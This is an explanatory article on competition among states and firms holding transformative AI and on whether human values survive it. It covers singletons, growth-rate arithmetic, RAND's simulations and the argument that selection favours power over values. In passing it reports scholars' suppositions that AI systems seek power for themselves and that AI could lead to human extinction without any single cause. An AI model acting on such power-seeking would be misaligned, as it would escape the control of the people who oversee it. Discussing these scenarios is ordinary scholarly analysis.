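# Competition among rival powers with transformative AI, and whether human values survive it

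## What it means for several powers to hold transformative AI

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the economy and the balance of power at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Much of the writing about its dangers is about a single system, or a single owner, far ahead of everyone else. Other work is about several states, companies or groups that hold AI of this kind, want different things and compete for dominance. The worry is that competition could favor actors who give up things people care about for speed or power over those who refuse, until little of what people care about is left. Critics reply that decent actors can adopt winning methods too, that restraint is often an advantage, and that a power strong enough to stop the competition could do more harm than the competition would.

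Competition among rival powers is a separate problem from alignment, which is the degree to which an AI system pursues what the people it serves want. A perfectly aligned system may serve a dictator, or a firm that has to cut every cost to stay in business. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends the term to economies, cultures and states, which can also satisfy people's wants more or less well.

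### Singletons and multipolar worlds

In *What is a Singleton?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) defines a singleton as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". This agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and it has effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. A democratic world republic would qualify, as would a superintelligent system (one far beyond human ability) that enforced a few background rules and otherwise stayed out of sight. Bostrom also allows a singleton with no headquarters. If all advanced cultures came to hold fundamentally the same values, he would count them as one agency, though this stretches the ordinary meaning of the word, since nobody in such a world need be in charge of anything. According to Bostrom, all these forms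 of singleton share the ability to solve global coordination problems such as arms races.

A multipolar scenario is a future in which several actors hold advanced AI and none can dictate to the rest. *Multipolar Scenarios*, a wiki entry on the AI safety research site Alignment Forum, defines the term more loosely, as any scenario where no single AI or agent takes over the world, and refers to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014).

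The same book supplied the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead in technology and other resources large enough to let its holder achieve complete world domination. Takahashi (2023), in *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence*, prefers a stricter test, which requires the holder to have effective countermeasures against every possible move by its opponents. A state might be able to destroy any rival and still fail this test because it has no countermeasure against a hidden submarine or a stolen copy of its software.

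A decisive strategic advantage is a lead over rivals, and a singleton is a world order that the leader might use it to build. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes how the leader could do this by using threats or military action to stop every other AI programme. If the leader chose not to, the world would remain multipolar, but only for as long as the leader allowed it. A singleton can also arise without any one power having such a lead. Bostrom points out that the League of Nations and the United Nations both grew out of world wars, and he suggests that another catastrophe could speed up support for something stronger.

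In 2005 Bostrom thought it more likely than not that life originating on Earth would eventually form a singleton. One could still form in Takahashi's multipolar scenario, where the agents have stalled short of a decisive strategic advantage but one of them might yet gain it. A multipolar world may therefore be temporary, and how long it lasts depends on whether a power that gets ahead can stay ahead.

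Polarity also comes in degrees. Scholars of international relations call a world unipolar, bipolar or multipolar depending on whether power has one, two or more centres, though an EA Forum (2021) wiki entry notes that some people use "multipolar" for anything that is not unipolar. Katja Grace (2015), in *Event*, a notice for a workshop with the economist Robin Hanson, uses a narrower sense: a society that continues to contain a large number of similarly influential agents. If one company owned 60 per cent of the world's computing power and four others owned 10 per cent each, that world might be multipolar in the loose sense but not in Grace's, and it seems much less stable than a world of a thousand equals.

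Analysts also disagree on how to count centres of power today. The Munich Security Conference describes one school that still sees a unipolar world and accuses its opponents of looking at "potential rather than realized power". Another school sees a new bipolar era, in which only the United States and China have the economic and military capabilities of a great power.

### Systems, owners and values

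People who call a future multipolar may be counting AI systems, the actors who control them, or the distinct sets of values those actors hold. These numbers can differ enormously, and treating them as interchangeable causes much confusion.

In *The Polarity Problem*, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein define polarity by the number of AI systems: one superintelligence shapes the future in a unipolar outcome, and several do in a multipolar one. This makes sense given their assumption that AI seeks power for itself, which makes each system an actor. They then offer a thought experiment in favour of having more systems. Suppose each new AI has a one in ten chance of sharing humanity's values. If a single AI wins, there is a 90 per cent chance that it does not share them. If a large population of AIs survives, about a tenth will be on humanity's side, and Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein judge this safer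 so long as the AIs do not fight long and ruinous wars.

The argument holds only if each system's values are independent of the others'. A thousand copies of one model would have the same values, or nearly the same, so having many systems adds no safety unless their values vary.

If two states have equally good AI and no other serious rival, neither can dictate to the other. Their world is bipolar in the strict sense and multipolar in the loose one, whether each state runs ten AI systems or ten million. Equal AI does not guarantee equal power, though, and if one state has twice as many factories and power stations, the balance may not last. The two governments would have less to compete over if they wanted much the same things, and if their goals were identical, Bostrom would call them a singleton.

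Five rival companies that hold all the advanced AI may still count as one power if they are in a single state whose government can tax them, inspect them and shut them down, because that government can limit their rivalry. Bostrom says explicitly that a singleton could contain many independent agents with different goals, as a liberal democracy does. If other states are still strong enough to defy this one, however, it is a leading power and not a singleton. And if the government comes to rely on the companies' AI for its own army and police, five could be the right count after all.

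If thousands of AI agents belong to one firm and all do what it wants, they amount to one actor with one set of values, and counting the systems would greatly overstate the number of actors. Agents that are poorly aligned and pursue their own aims are separate actors, and Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's method is then the right one to use. Even a firm whose agents all obey it is a singleton only if no government can stop it.

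A world of many firms under one enforced treaty is the hardest to classify. Takahashi lists international treaties among the things that produce a multipolar world, because they can halt the agents before any of them gains a decisive strategic advantage. The same treaty might produce a singleton by Bostrom's definition. The two views disagree less than they seem to, because the classification depends on how much the treaty covers and whether anyone can leave. A treaty that capped the size of AI systems, and that a large state could quit without penalty, would leave the world multipolar. If the enforcing body could instead hold every member to the rules, defeat any challenge to itself, and settle questions of tax and territory, the result would be a singleton, even with thousands of competing firms and as many opinions about how to live. Most proposed treaties would presumably fall in between.

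For the survival of human values, the label matters less than whether anyone can change the terms on which the rivals compete.

### Efficiency and human values

Efficiency in this debate means output or power per unit of resources, such as goods per worker, computation per watt or territory held per soldier. Human values include welfare, leisure, consent, protection of the weak and time to reflect. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in his July 2025 talk *Can goodness compete?*, adds consciousness, pleasure and beauty. He compares these goods to holidays in a very intense job, where staff get just enough time off to keep them working, or none. Fierce enough competition might likewise limit even consciousness to what helps production, and favour unconscious workers if they turned out to be cheaper.

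Efficiency and human values can support each other. Rested people often work better, and a government whose citizens accept it can spend less on police. Carlsmith claims only that power and goodness are different concepts and grants that they may coincide in practice. How far efficiency conflicts with human values is an empirical question, and the answer can change. A state that needs healthy, willing workers has a reason to look after them, but it loses that reason if machines do the work.

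Carlsmith distinguishes labour from the values that direct it. For example, when a parent hires a security guard to protect the children, the guard supplies the labour, but the parent's values direct it. Carlsmith argues that in the long run, biological humans will be hopelessly uncompetitive at almost every kind of work. Human values need not lose as a result, because AI could do the work on people's behalf, as the guard does for the parent.

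### Where the worry came from

Robin Hanson's *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), an early treatment of the problem, modelled a race to colonise the universe. Bostrom cites it for the prediction that, without a singleton, the racers would use up the resources they were racing for. Bostrom's essay *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) generalised the point, arguing that evolution has no built-in tendency to produce valuable things. A population left to compete might therefore evolve into something dreadful, and a singleton could prevent this by changing which traits evolution favours. His *Superintelligence* (2014) devoted a chapter to multipolar worlds, including economies where cheap digital workers drive human wages below subsistence.

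The problem is often called Moloch, after Scott Alexander's essay *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), which uses an ancient god of child sacrifice as an image for competition that makes everyone give up what they love to keep pace. *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* (2026), the transcript of a talk by the AI researcher Beren Millidge, introduces a future of many competing AIs as the "MOLOCH world" that Alexander wrote about. Carlsmith calls Alexander's essay a classic but thinks it conflates races that leave every participant worse off with contests that good values would lose even if nobody wasted anything.

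More recent work pays more attention to ordinary institutions. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), Andrew Critch told stories in which AI leads to human extinction without any single person or machine being the cause. In 2025, Carlsmith asked whether having good values is itself a competitive disadvantage, and Kulveit and colleagues argued that people could gradually lose their influence over economies and states without any AI seizing power.

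### The contenders at the end of 2026

As of December 2026, the strongest publicly available models come from three American developers, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, are some months behind, though China leads in open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Unlike the companies, the American and Chinese governments have armies, courts, and the power to grant or refuse land, electricity and exports. The situation therefore combines the case of two rival states with the case of rival companies under one state. It is debatable whether today's systems are already transformative, but none of these actors can dictate to all the others.

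Some influential Americans hope that this will change. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who would offer China a deal once it is clear that the United States "will decisively win". It also quotes Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, on the possibility of democracies turning superior AI into a durable advantage, an "eternal 1991". Both men picture a multipolar contest that ends with one side well ahead, and want that side to use its lead to set terms.

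In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries to assess 24 risks, including "competitive dynamics". They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and then revise their answers, over three rounds from September to November 2025. Competitive dynamics ranked second by severity, with a mean of 3.49 on a five-point scale, tied to two decimal places with dangerous AI capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks. The top five risks were all within 0.05 of a point, so the ranking shows little more than that competitive dynamics was near the top.

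On average, the experts gave competitive dynamics a 16.6 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if governments and companies carried on as usual. With pragmatic, cost-effective countermeasures, their estimate fell to 7 per cent, one of the largest drops in the study. That is encouraging if the experts are right, but Saeri and colleagues deliberately left the countermeasures vague, so different experts may have imagined quite different policies.

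A catastrophe here meant, for instance, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses, a far lower threshold than the 800 million deaths used in some forecasting tournaments. The experts specialized in AI risk but had no track record as forecasters, some had volunteered, and each rated severity only in fields they claimed to know. When the whole panel chose its top three concerns from the full list, competitive dynamics were not among the top five.

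The category is also narrower than the worry about values. Saeri and colleagues defined it as a race among developers or "state-like actors" that raises the risk of unsafe and error-prone systems, and they asked about the years to 2030. Their survey would hardly capture a slow loss of leisure, consent or concern for the weak. Experts also rated the opposite danger, the concentration of power in a few hands. It scored 3.47 for severity, and they put its chance of catastrophe at 18 per cent, slightly above the figure for competition.

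## How small advantages grow, hold or fade

If two rivals' resources grow at steady but different rates, the faster-growing rival ends up with nearly all of their combined resources, however slight the difference. This can take anywhere from a year to well over a millennium, depending on the size of the difference, the starting shares and the overall pace of growth.

### Steady growth

Let one rival's resources grow at a rate g and the other's at g + s, so that s is the second rival's growth advantage. Divide one by the other and the common rate g cancels. The ratio R of the faster rival's resources to the slower one's is then

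R(t) = R(0) × e^(st)

If one power's economy grows two percentage points a year faster than a rival's, its size relative to the rival's doubles about every 35 years, whether the world economy is booming or barely growing.

A share behaves differently from a ratio because it cannot exceed 100 per cent. If the faster rival starts with a share p of the total, its share at time t is

share(t) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p) × e^(−st))

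This is the S-shaped logistic curve, which biologists also use for the spread of a favoured gene. A small share grows almost exponentially, climbs most steeply at one half, and then levels off because the other side has little share left. Going from 1 to 50 per cent takes exactly as long as going from 50 to 99. Halfway through the first period, the faster-growing rival has only 9 per cent, and onlookers could easily dismiss it.

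An actor with 1 per cent of the world's resources might grow 10 per cent faster than everyone else, say at 3.3 per cent a year against 3. To hold half, it must increase the ratio of its resources to everyone else's 99-fold, from 1 to 99 to 1 to 1. Because its growth advantage is only a tenth of the others' growth rate, the others' resources grow in that time by a factor of 99 to the tenth power, which is about 10^20, or 66 doublings. The table compares this case with a larger advantage and with a larger starting share.

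| | 1% share, 10% faster | 1% share, 50% faster | 10% share, 10% faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doublings of the rest before the actor holds half | 66 | 13 | 32 |
| Growth of the rest in that time | about 10^20 | about 10,000-fold | about 3.5 billion-fold |
| Time, if the rest double every 25 years | 1,650 years | 330 years | 790 years |
| Time, if they double every year | 66 years | 13 years | 32 years |
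| Time, if they double every month | 5.5 years | 13 months | 2.6 years |

Growth by a factor of 10^20 may be physically impossible. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson notes that less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches Earth, and suggests that capturing all of the sun's energy could raise output about a billion-fold, if raw materials allowed. That is only about 30 doublings, over which the actor that grows 10 per cent faster would increase its share from 1 per cent to about 7.5 per cent. If growth then stopped for everyone, the shares would stay there. More efficient use of energy, or energy from other stars, would leave room for more growth, but reaching 10^20 would take a further hundred-billion-fold increase.

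An actor that grows 50 per cent faster would have more than 99 per cent of everything within the same 30 doublings. A claim that competition will eliminate a trait is therefore of little use without an estimate of how much the trait slows growth, and for how long. The arithmetic also assumes that slower rivals never copy the source of the faster one's advantage.

### What markets select for

Economists have worked out exactly which traders gain share in some simple markets. *The Market Organism* (Blume and Easley, 2006) starts with an economy where one of two events, A or B, happens in each period. Traders can buy one security that pays out if A happens and another that pays out if B does. Each trader saves a fixed fraction of her wealth, with more patient traders saving a larger fraction, and splits her savings between the two securities according to how probable she thinks each event is.

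Suppose A happens 60 per cent of the time. One trader knows this, while another thinks the chance is 50 per cent. The first trader's wealth relative to the second's rises by a fifth (0.6/0.5) whenever A happens and falls by a fifth (0.4/0.5) whenever B happens. Because A is more common, the first trader gains on the second by about 2 per cent a period on average, which is s in the formula above. From an equal start, she would typically have about 7.5 times as much as the other after 100 periods. Over so short a run, luck would still leave the mistaken trader ahead about 18 times in 100.

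Patience can outweigh accuracy. If the mistaken trader saves 98 per cent of her wealth each period and the accurate one saves 95, the mistaken one gains about 1.1 per cent a period on the other and eventually owns almost everything. Blume and Easley combine the two traits in a "survival index", which is the logarithm of a trader's discount factor (the weight she gives the next period relative to this one) minus a measure of the error in her beliefs. Any trader whose index is below the highest vanishes, meaning that her consumption falls towards zero. With more than three possible events, even a trader tied for the highest index vanishes if her beliefs lie in between those of the others who are tied.

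The index does not depend on attitudes to risk. *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (Blume and Easley, 2006) proves that when markets are complete, meaning that people can trade claims on every possible event, only discount factors and beliefs determine who survives. This is mildly good news for anyone worried about values, since unusual tastes don't endanger traders who are patient and well informed. Traders who want to consume early lose their share of resources to those who will wait, but they do so by choice. Nobody robs or coerces anyone in these models, and a trader who vanishes has sold her future consumption for more consumption earlier.

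*Heterogeneity, Selection, and Wealth Dynamics* (Blume and Easley, 2010) lists cases in which markets may fail to select for accurate beliefs, such as when markets are incomplete, when patience and accuracy are correlated, or when consumption grows too quickly. In one of its examples with incomplete markets, a trader who is far too optimistic saves too much and ends up dominant. Transformative AI could well bring very fast growth, so the theorem that markets select for accurate beliefs may not hold in the world where people most want to apply it.

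*Optimality and natural selection in markets* (Blume and Easley, 2002) finds that selection favours firms that maximise profit, but that a market shaped by this selection does not behave in the long run like the textbook market in which every firm maximises profit from the start.

Even a very small advantage can eventually drive a competitor out of a market. *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents* (Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos, 2025) compares two kinds of learner that invest in the same market. A Bayesian learner has a list of possible models of the world and shifts its confidence among them as evidence comes in. A no-regret learner needs no model and adjusts its investments until its average growth approaches that of the best fixed strategy in hindsight. The no-regret learner's average shortfall shrinks towards zero, but its total shortfall keeps growing, so a Bayesian with the true model on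 its list still drives it out of the market. This can take a long time. If the total shortfall in the logarithm of wealth grows as half the logarithm of time, the no-regret learner's relative wealth takes 10,000 periods to fall to a hundredth of its starting value.

The Bayesian's advantage is fragile, though. If her list of models omits the true one, or she makes even tiny random errors in weighing new evidence against old beliefs, she is the one who vanishes. A single change in the odds can also do her lasting damage. This kind of competition rewards whoever best fits the current environment, so a strategy that wins in a stable, well-understood world may lose badly once the world changes.

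### Growth that speeds up with size

Under steady growth, a large economy grows no faster than a small one. American output is about eight times British output, and if both grow at 3 per cent a year, the American economy will still be eight times as large in a century. Davidson argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can automate both mental and physical work, may change this. Today a country cannot simply use its output to buy a larger workforce. With AGI it could build more AI systems and robots, and the extra output they produced would pay for still more. Its growth rate would then rise as its economy grew. Davidson acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth much.

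In his simplest version, a country's growth rate is proportional to its output Y. If the constant of proportionality is k and output starts at Y₀, then

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Suppose two blocs start with outputs of 60 and 40, and k is 0.001. The larger bloc initially grows by 6 per cent a year and the smaller by 4 per cent. The last column of the table shows the larger bloc's share if those rates never changed.

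| Year | Leader's output | Follower's output | Leader's share | Share with steady growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% | 60% |
| 5 | 86 | 50 | 63% | 62% |
| 10 | 150 | 67 | 69% | 65% |
| 15 | 600 | 100 | 86% | 67% |
| 16 | 1,500 | 111 | 93% | 67% |

The two kinds of growth look almost the same for the first five years. By year 15, the leader is growing at 60 per cent a year and the follower at 10 per cent. The formula gives the leader infinite output after 16.7 years, which is impossible, so it can only describe part of the path before growth reaches some limit.

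Both blocs are on the same path, and the leader is always 8.3 years further along it. At the start, this puts the leader's output 50% above its rival's. If output came to double every year and kept doing so, the same 8.3-year gap would make the leader's output more than 300 times its rival's. On this view, a leader can pull further ahead simply by being in front when growth speeds up, even if it is no better than its rival at anything.

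### Whether a leader could outgrow everyone else

Trade is the first of four objections that Davidson considers. Countries that trade with one another tend to grow as a single economy would, so the contest is between trading blocs. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, and the rest of the world would outgrow it if other countries traded freely with one another but not with it. A country or bloc therefore has to start with more than half of world output to outgrow the rest.

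Forethought considers it plausible that the leader in AI would come to produce more than half of world output. Britain's share rose eightfold around the industrial revolution, and a similar gain would take the United States from a quarter to about 70 per cent. (The calculation multiplies the ratio of American output to everyone else's by eight, from 1:3 to 8:3.) The comparison is loose, because Britain's share rose from about 1 per cent to 8 over four centuries and never came close to half. A bloc of the United States and its allies already produces slightly more than half of world output. The United States contributes about 25 per cent, the European Union 15, and Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia about 10 between them. Without the European Union, the bloc's share would be about 35 per cent.

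The second objection is that no country can make everything it needs. The Dutch firm ASML, for example, makes machines that are essential for advanced chips, and without them the United States would have to rediscover much of what ASML knows. Davidson replies that if a break in trade cut every country's output to a third, a country with more than half of the world's output would still have more than half. A country that could manage without trade could also demand terms that let it keep pulling ahead, or it could withdraw from trade gradually.

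This reply depends heavily on equal losses. In the example above, if the leader's output fell by two-thirds, from 60 to 20, and the follower's fell by half, from 40 to 20, the lead would be gone. Timing also matters, because by the formula a leader that fell from 60 to 20 would need 33 years to recover, while one that fell from 6,000 to 2,000 would need only four months. A leader planning to break away would therefore do better to keep trading until growth was very fast, but its rivals would be learning from it in the meantime.

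That learning is the basis of the third objection, diffusion, which Davidson finds the most convincing. Followers can copy technology that the leader had to discover. Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for long stretches of the twentieth century by adopting existing technology. AI companies reveal a lot just by announcing results. According to Davidson, OpenAI's announcement of its reasoning model o1, which included a graph of how performance rose with computing power, made such systems much easier to reproduce. Rivals can also take apart any robot or chip they can buy.

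The leader's own companies would spread its technology too. Davidson imagines American AI systems teaching German workers to build advanced robots in German factories. Most of the world's workers and factories are outside the United States, so American firms would make a lot of money this way. If several of them competed for the business, the Germans might keep most of the gains. To stop the spread, the American government would have to ban sales that make the United States richer. Davidson thinks such a ban could happen if a small group seized power and wanted to dominate the world, or if a bloc of allies extended today's export controls on AI chips in order to outgrow authoritarian states.

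But copying may be too slow to help. If people have to reverse-engineer a product themselves, they need months or years, however fast the leader's economy is moving. In an economy that changes a hundred times faster than today's, the copy would be obsolete before it was finished. A follower with AI nearly as good as the leader's could copy much faster, so how much diffusion helps a follower depends partly on whether it already has good AI.

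The fourth objection is that forming a bloc sets a precedent. Imagine 100 people with equal wealth. If 51 of them form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. People who saw this coming might refuse to form the first bloc. Davidson offers several replies and considers two especially strong: a shared ideology could hold a bloc together, and a single country's government could stop part of its own economy from breaking away. The first seems optimistic to me, because alliances of convenience have often split once the common rival was beaten.

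 A government's hold over its own territory looks like the firmer ground.

Davidson tentatively concludes that the leading country or its bloc could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only through a determined, well-coordinated effort to keep its technology from spreading. He is unsure whether anyone would make that effort. He does not consider military responses, though a poor country with nuclear weapons can still deter a rich one.

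An economic lead might also become permanent if the leader used it to claim new resources. Once technology reaches its limits, followers can catch up, and a lead based on better technology disappears. Forethought points out that a country with 90 per cent of world output could take 90 per cent of the solar system's energy and keep that share after everyone had the same technology. It is less clear whether a country with 60 per cent could take nearly all of it, since its rivals would have strong reasons to claim their part.

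Davidson thinks a single company is less likely to outgrow the world, but he does not rule it out. Suppose one company alone had the best AI and owned $1 trillion of factories and machines, while the rest of the world owned $400 trillion. If its rivals needed nine months to catch up in AI, the company would have to double its factories and machines every month to overtake the rest of the world in time. Davidson at first expected that, soon after AGI, doubling would take about a year. He later decided that he should consider the period after AI had rapidly improved its own software, and he then found the scenario more plausible.

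### RAND's simulations

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), published by the American research organisation RAND, models the same contest in more detail. The title refers to an economic lead that reinforces itself until rivals can no longer catch up. Such a lead gives its holder the resources for dominance, but Sytsma does not claim that the holder could or would force others to obey.

The model has two blocs, a leader and a follower, and tracks the gaps between them in the quality of their AI, in how widely they deploy it, and in their hardware. All gaps are in logarithms, so a gap of 0.69 means that the leader has twice as much. Leaving aside the leader's temporary head start, the gaps change as follows:

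- change in technology gap = λ₁ × technology gap + β × deployment gap
- change in deployment gap = λ₂ × deployment gap + ρ × technology gap − a penalty if deployment outruns hardware
- change in hardware gap = λ₃ × hardware gap + μ × income gap

A negative λ₁ means that diffusion closes the technology gap. At −0.14, half of the gap disappears in about five years if nothing else affects it. A positive λ₁ means that better AI helps its owner improve AI faster, so the gap widens by itself, as in an intelligence explosion. The other letters stand for links between the gaps. The leader learns from deployment how to improve its AI (β), better AI is easier to deploy (ρ), and higher income pays for more hardware (μ). When hardware is scarce, the technology gap depends on the AI that the leader can run.

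A lead can reinforce itself even while technology diffuses. If hardware is plentiful and both λ₁ and λ₂ are negative, the gaps still widen whenever β × ρ is greater than λ₁ × λ₂. For example, if both λs are −0.2, their product is 0.04, so the lead fades when β and ρ are both 0.1 (a product of 0.01) and grows when both are 0.9 (a product of 0.81). Scarce hardware slows this feedback loop but may create another, in which the leader spends its extra income on hardware that the follower cannot afford.

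Nobody knows the values of most of these parameters, so Sytsma drew them at random from wide ranges and ran the model 4,000 times, simulating 20 years each time. The runs covered head starts of 3, 6, 12 and 24 months, with investment responding either quickly or slowly to differences in productivity. The table shows the percentage of runs with each outcome.

| Head start | Investment | Lead fades | Lead grows, but stays below 100-fold | Income gap reaches 100-fold |
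|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | fast | 20.4 | 33.8 | 45.8 |
| 3 months | slow | 23.6 | 37.6 | 38.8 |
| 6 months | fast | 20.2 | 27.0 | 52.8 |
| 6 months | slow | 22.2 | 33.0 | 44.8 |
| 12 months | fast | 20.6 | 22.8 | 56.6 |
| 12 months | slow | 20.0 | 34.4 | 45.6 |
| 24 months | fast | 21.6 | 16.4 | 62.0 |
| 24 months | slow | 20.2 | 21.4 | 58.4 |

A longer head start makes extreme gaps more common but hardly changes how often the lead fades, because that depends on the feedbacks. In the middle group of runs, the leader's income after 20 years was on average only about 1.3 times the follower's.

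These percentages depend on the range Sytsma chose for λ₁, so they are not probabilities. Sytsma drew λ₁ evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, and this choice alone made technology reinforce itself in about five eighths of the runs. The upper limit comes from a rough calculation, which assumes that a quarter of the leader's extra speed in software remains after the technology spreads to rivals.

The results depend heavily on the range chosen for λ₁. Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 1,942 had a positive λ₁. One would expect roughly 2,500 runs to have a positive value, so nearly four fifths of those reached a hundredfold gap. In the other 1,500 or so, the lead faded more than half the time and grew to a hundredfold gap in only 82 runs. A reader who put the chance of self-reinforcing technology at one in ten, and accepted everything else in the model, would expect a hundredfold gap about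 13 per cent of the time instead of 51.

Other simplifications bias the results in both directions. Sytsma assumes that AI can replace human labour perfectly and that nobody loses control of it. The model has no alliances and no explicit trade in goods, and diffusion does not get stronger as the gap widens. Sytsma notes that if it did, some leads that grow without limit in the model would level off, though possibly at a very large size. In further runs that let the follower fight back, acting early generally worked better than acting late.

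### Diffusion in practice

The model's results depend above all on whether followers can copy AI faster than leaders can improve it. According to Forethought, the developers of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 copied American companies' training techniques and improved on them. Followers can copy more directly through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. OpenAI has accused DeepSeek of doing this. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using it to build competing models.

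An accusation does not show how much of DeepSeek's progress came from copying, but copying was possible in the way Davidson describes in his third objection. American companies sell access to their models because it is profitable, and rivals can train their own models on the outputs. Distillation does not give a follower chips or power stations, so in Sytsma's terms it narrows the technology gap but not the hardware gap. It also requires access to the stronger model, which a company can withhold if it is willing to lose the revenue.

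A follower that depends on copying also stays some time behind the leader, and the same delay leaves a larger gap in output when growth is faster. When output doubles every 25 years, a follower six months behind produces only 1.4 per cent less than the leader. If output doubled every year, the leader would produce 1.4 times as much as the follower, and if it doubled every month, 64 times as much. Copying that is fast enough to keep today's rivals close could therefore leave them far apart in a much faster-growing economy, unless it sped up as well.

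## The argument that competition favours power over human values

A growth advantage need not come from better technology. A company may also outgrow its rivals because it has given up something they insist on keeping, such as rest days for its staff or honesty towards its customers. The argument that competition favours power over human values is about advantages of this kind. It has six premises:

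1. Actors differ in what they value.
2. Some values cost power, because acting on them slows the growth of an actor's resources.
3. Actors can use the power they gain to gain more.
4. Values persist as actors grow, copy themselves or appoint successors.
5. Nothing stops the process.
6. The process runs long enough to matter.

If all six are true, the actors whose values least reduce their power will end up with nearly all of the world's resources, whether or not anyone wanted this.

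The conclusion is that humane actors' share of the world economy would dwindle, though they could still keep getting richer. If the economy grew 10,000-fold, a tenth of one per cent of it would be ten times today's entire output, and they could live very well on that if the others left them alone. The winners need not be cruel and might simply care about things that happen to be useful for growth.

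### Objections to the premises

People's values might converge, which would leave little for selection to act on. Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, describes three ways this could happen. Much political disagreement may be about facts rather than values, and better social science could settle it. There may be moral truths that people will discover as they discovered the laws of physics. Even without such truths, everyone might reach similar conclusions after enough careful thought. But the agreement would have to be almost universal, because a tiny dissenting minority could dominate eventually if it grew faster. People would also have to stop creating AI agents with new goals, or at least keep those agents from becoming powerful.

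A value that handicaps an actor in one setting may help it in another. Carlsmith doubts that actors can be ranked on a single scale of competitiveness, since a shark beats a gorilla in water but loses to it on land. Selection can still remove a value that is a handicap in most settings. An actor that spends a tenth of its income on something that brings no return has less to invest in any setting. More hopefully, the things people care about may accompany the abilities that win. Carlsmith points out that even the most ruthless competitors would need great intelligence to build spaceships, and that consciousness may come with any mind able to reflect on itself. He is less hopeful about beauty, since missiles, for example, have little of it. He worries more generally that two things that usually occur together will stop doing so once competition rewards only one of them.

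Copying can stop an advantage from building on itself. If one firm abolishes rest days and all its rivals do the same within a month, the firm gains no lasting lead, but rest days disappear everywhere. Copying has then protected the rivals but not the human value of rest. It would protect both only if the rivals could match the firm's output without abolishing rest days.

For selection to favour ruthlessness over time, a ruthless founder's heirs need only be more ruthless than average. Values are sometimes lost as companies change hands, voters change their minds, and children disagree with their parents, but AI could make inheritance far more reliable. Assadi notes that AI systems need not age or die, can correct errors in their stored data, and might return to an earlier state if their goals drift. A civilisation that left its main decisions to such systems could therefore keep its values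 indefinitely, which he gives as a reason why humanity might be able to choose its future. Among rivals, however, the same technology would also preserve the differences in values on which selection acts.

Assadi thinks that a world government, strong coordination between states or a large advantage for defenders could each stop the process. Any of these would have to come before competition changed what the survivors wanted. Otherwise, the survivors might use their new freedom to choose a future that their predecessors would have hated.

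An actor that grows only slightly more slowly than its rivals can hold its place for centuries, and technology may change what is advantageous long before the actor loses that place. Transformative AI could make slower-growing actors fall behind sooner. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI able to replace human researchers would probably drive a century of technological progress in less than ten years. But if growth and technological change sped up equally, rivals would get no more rounds of growth between major inventions. Faster progress strengthens the argument only if actors grow and copy themselves faster than technology changes the conditions under which they compete.

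### Races that everyone would end, and contests that the winners would not

Carlsmith separates selection between values from a more familiar problem, negative-sum competition, which leaves every participant worse off than they would be under an agreement they could have made. In an arms race, for example, both states would rather have small arsenals and spend the savings on something else, but each builds weapons only because the other does. Both therefore have a reason to seek an agreement, though they may not trust each other enough to make one.

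Selection between values can continue without any waste, and the winners have no reason to end it. Carlsmith's extreme case is an actor with locust-like values, who prizes growth and consuming resources for their own sake. Suppose two actors race to colonise 100 galaxies, and each burns 20 and ends with 30. If they had agreed to go slowly, each could have had 50. If one wants to fill its galaxies with happy people and the other with paperclips, both gain from the agreement. A locust would gain nothing, because it likes burning one galaxy to reach the next slightly sooner. Carlsmith thinks trying to cooperate with such an actor makes as little sense as trying to cooperate with a leopard.

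Ordinary cases are often a mixture. Ten law firms, for example, might all make their staff work through August. If the partners of all ten would rather take the month off, a binding agreement to close for the month would help everyone. But if the partners of one firm love working in August, they will refuse to sign, and the other nine must force them, buy them off or lose business to them.

Carlsmith is optimistic that people can avoid many negative-sum races by coordinating. But stopping selection would require preventing certain actors from coming into existence or growing, against their will, and he finds that frightening too.

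### Value erosion and evolutionary futures

The terms "value erosion" and "lock-in" are easy to confuse. Value erosion is the gradual loss of what people care about because actors who give it up outcompete those who keep it. The EA Forum's *Value erosion* entry quotes the AI governance researcher Allan Dafoe, who wrote in 2020 of "the proliferation of forms of life" that "lock-in bad values". His forms of life include countries, companies and autonomous AIs.

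Assadi calls a future "evolutionary" if competition takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. To qualify, the world must differ persistently and significantly from the one the dominant actors would have chosen, if they could, before the competition began. A compromise that leaves everyone a little dissatisfied does not count, nor does competition that someone sets up on purpose, as legislators do with markets and elections.

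Value erosion is bad by definition, while an evolutionary future may be good or bad. If competition produced a delightful world that nobody had planned, it would be an evolutionary future without value erosion. Value erosion could also occur without an evolutionary future. If the dominant actors had locust-like values from the start and crowded out everyone else, most people would lose what they cared about, but the dominant actors would have got the future they wanted.

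### Farming and nuclear power

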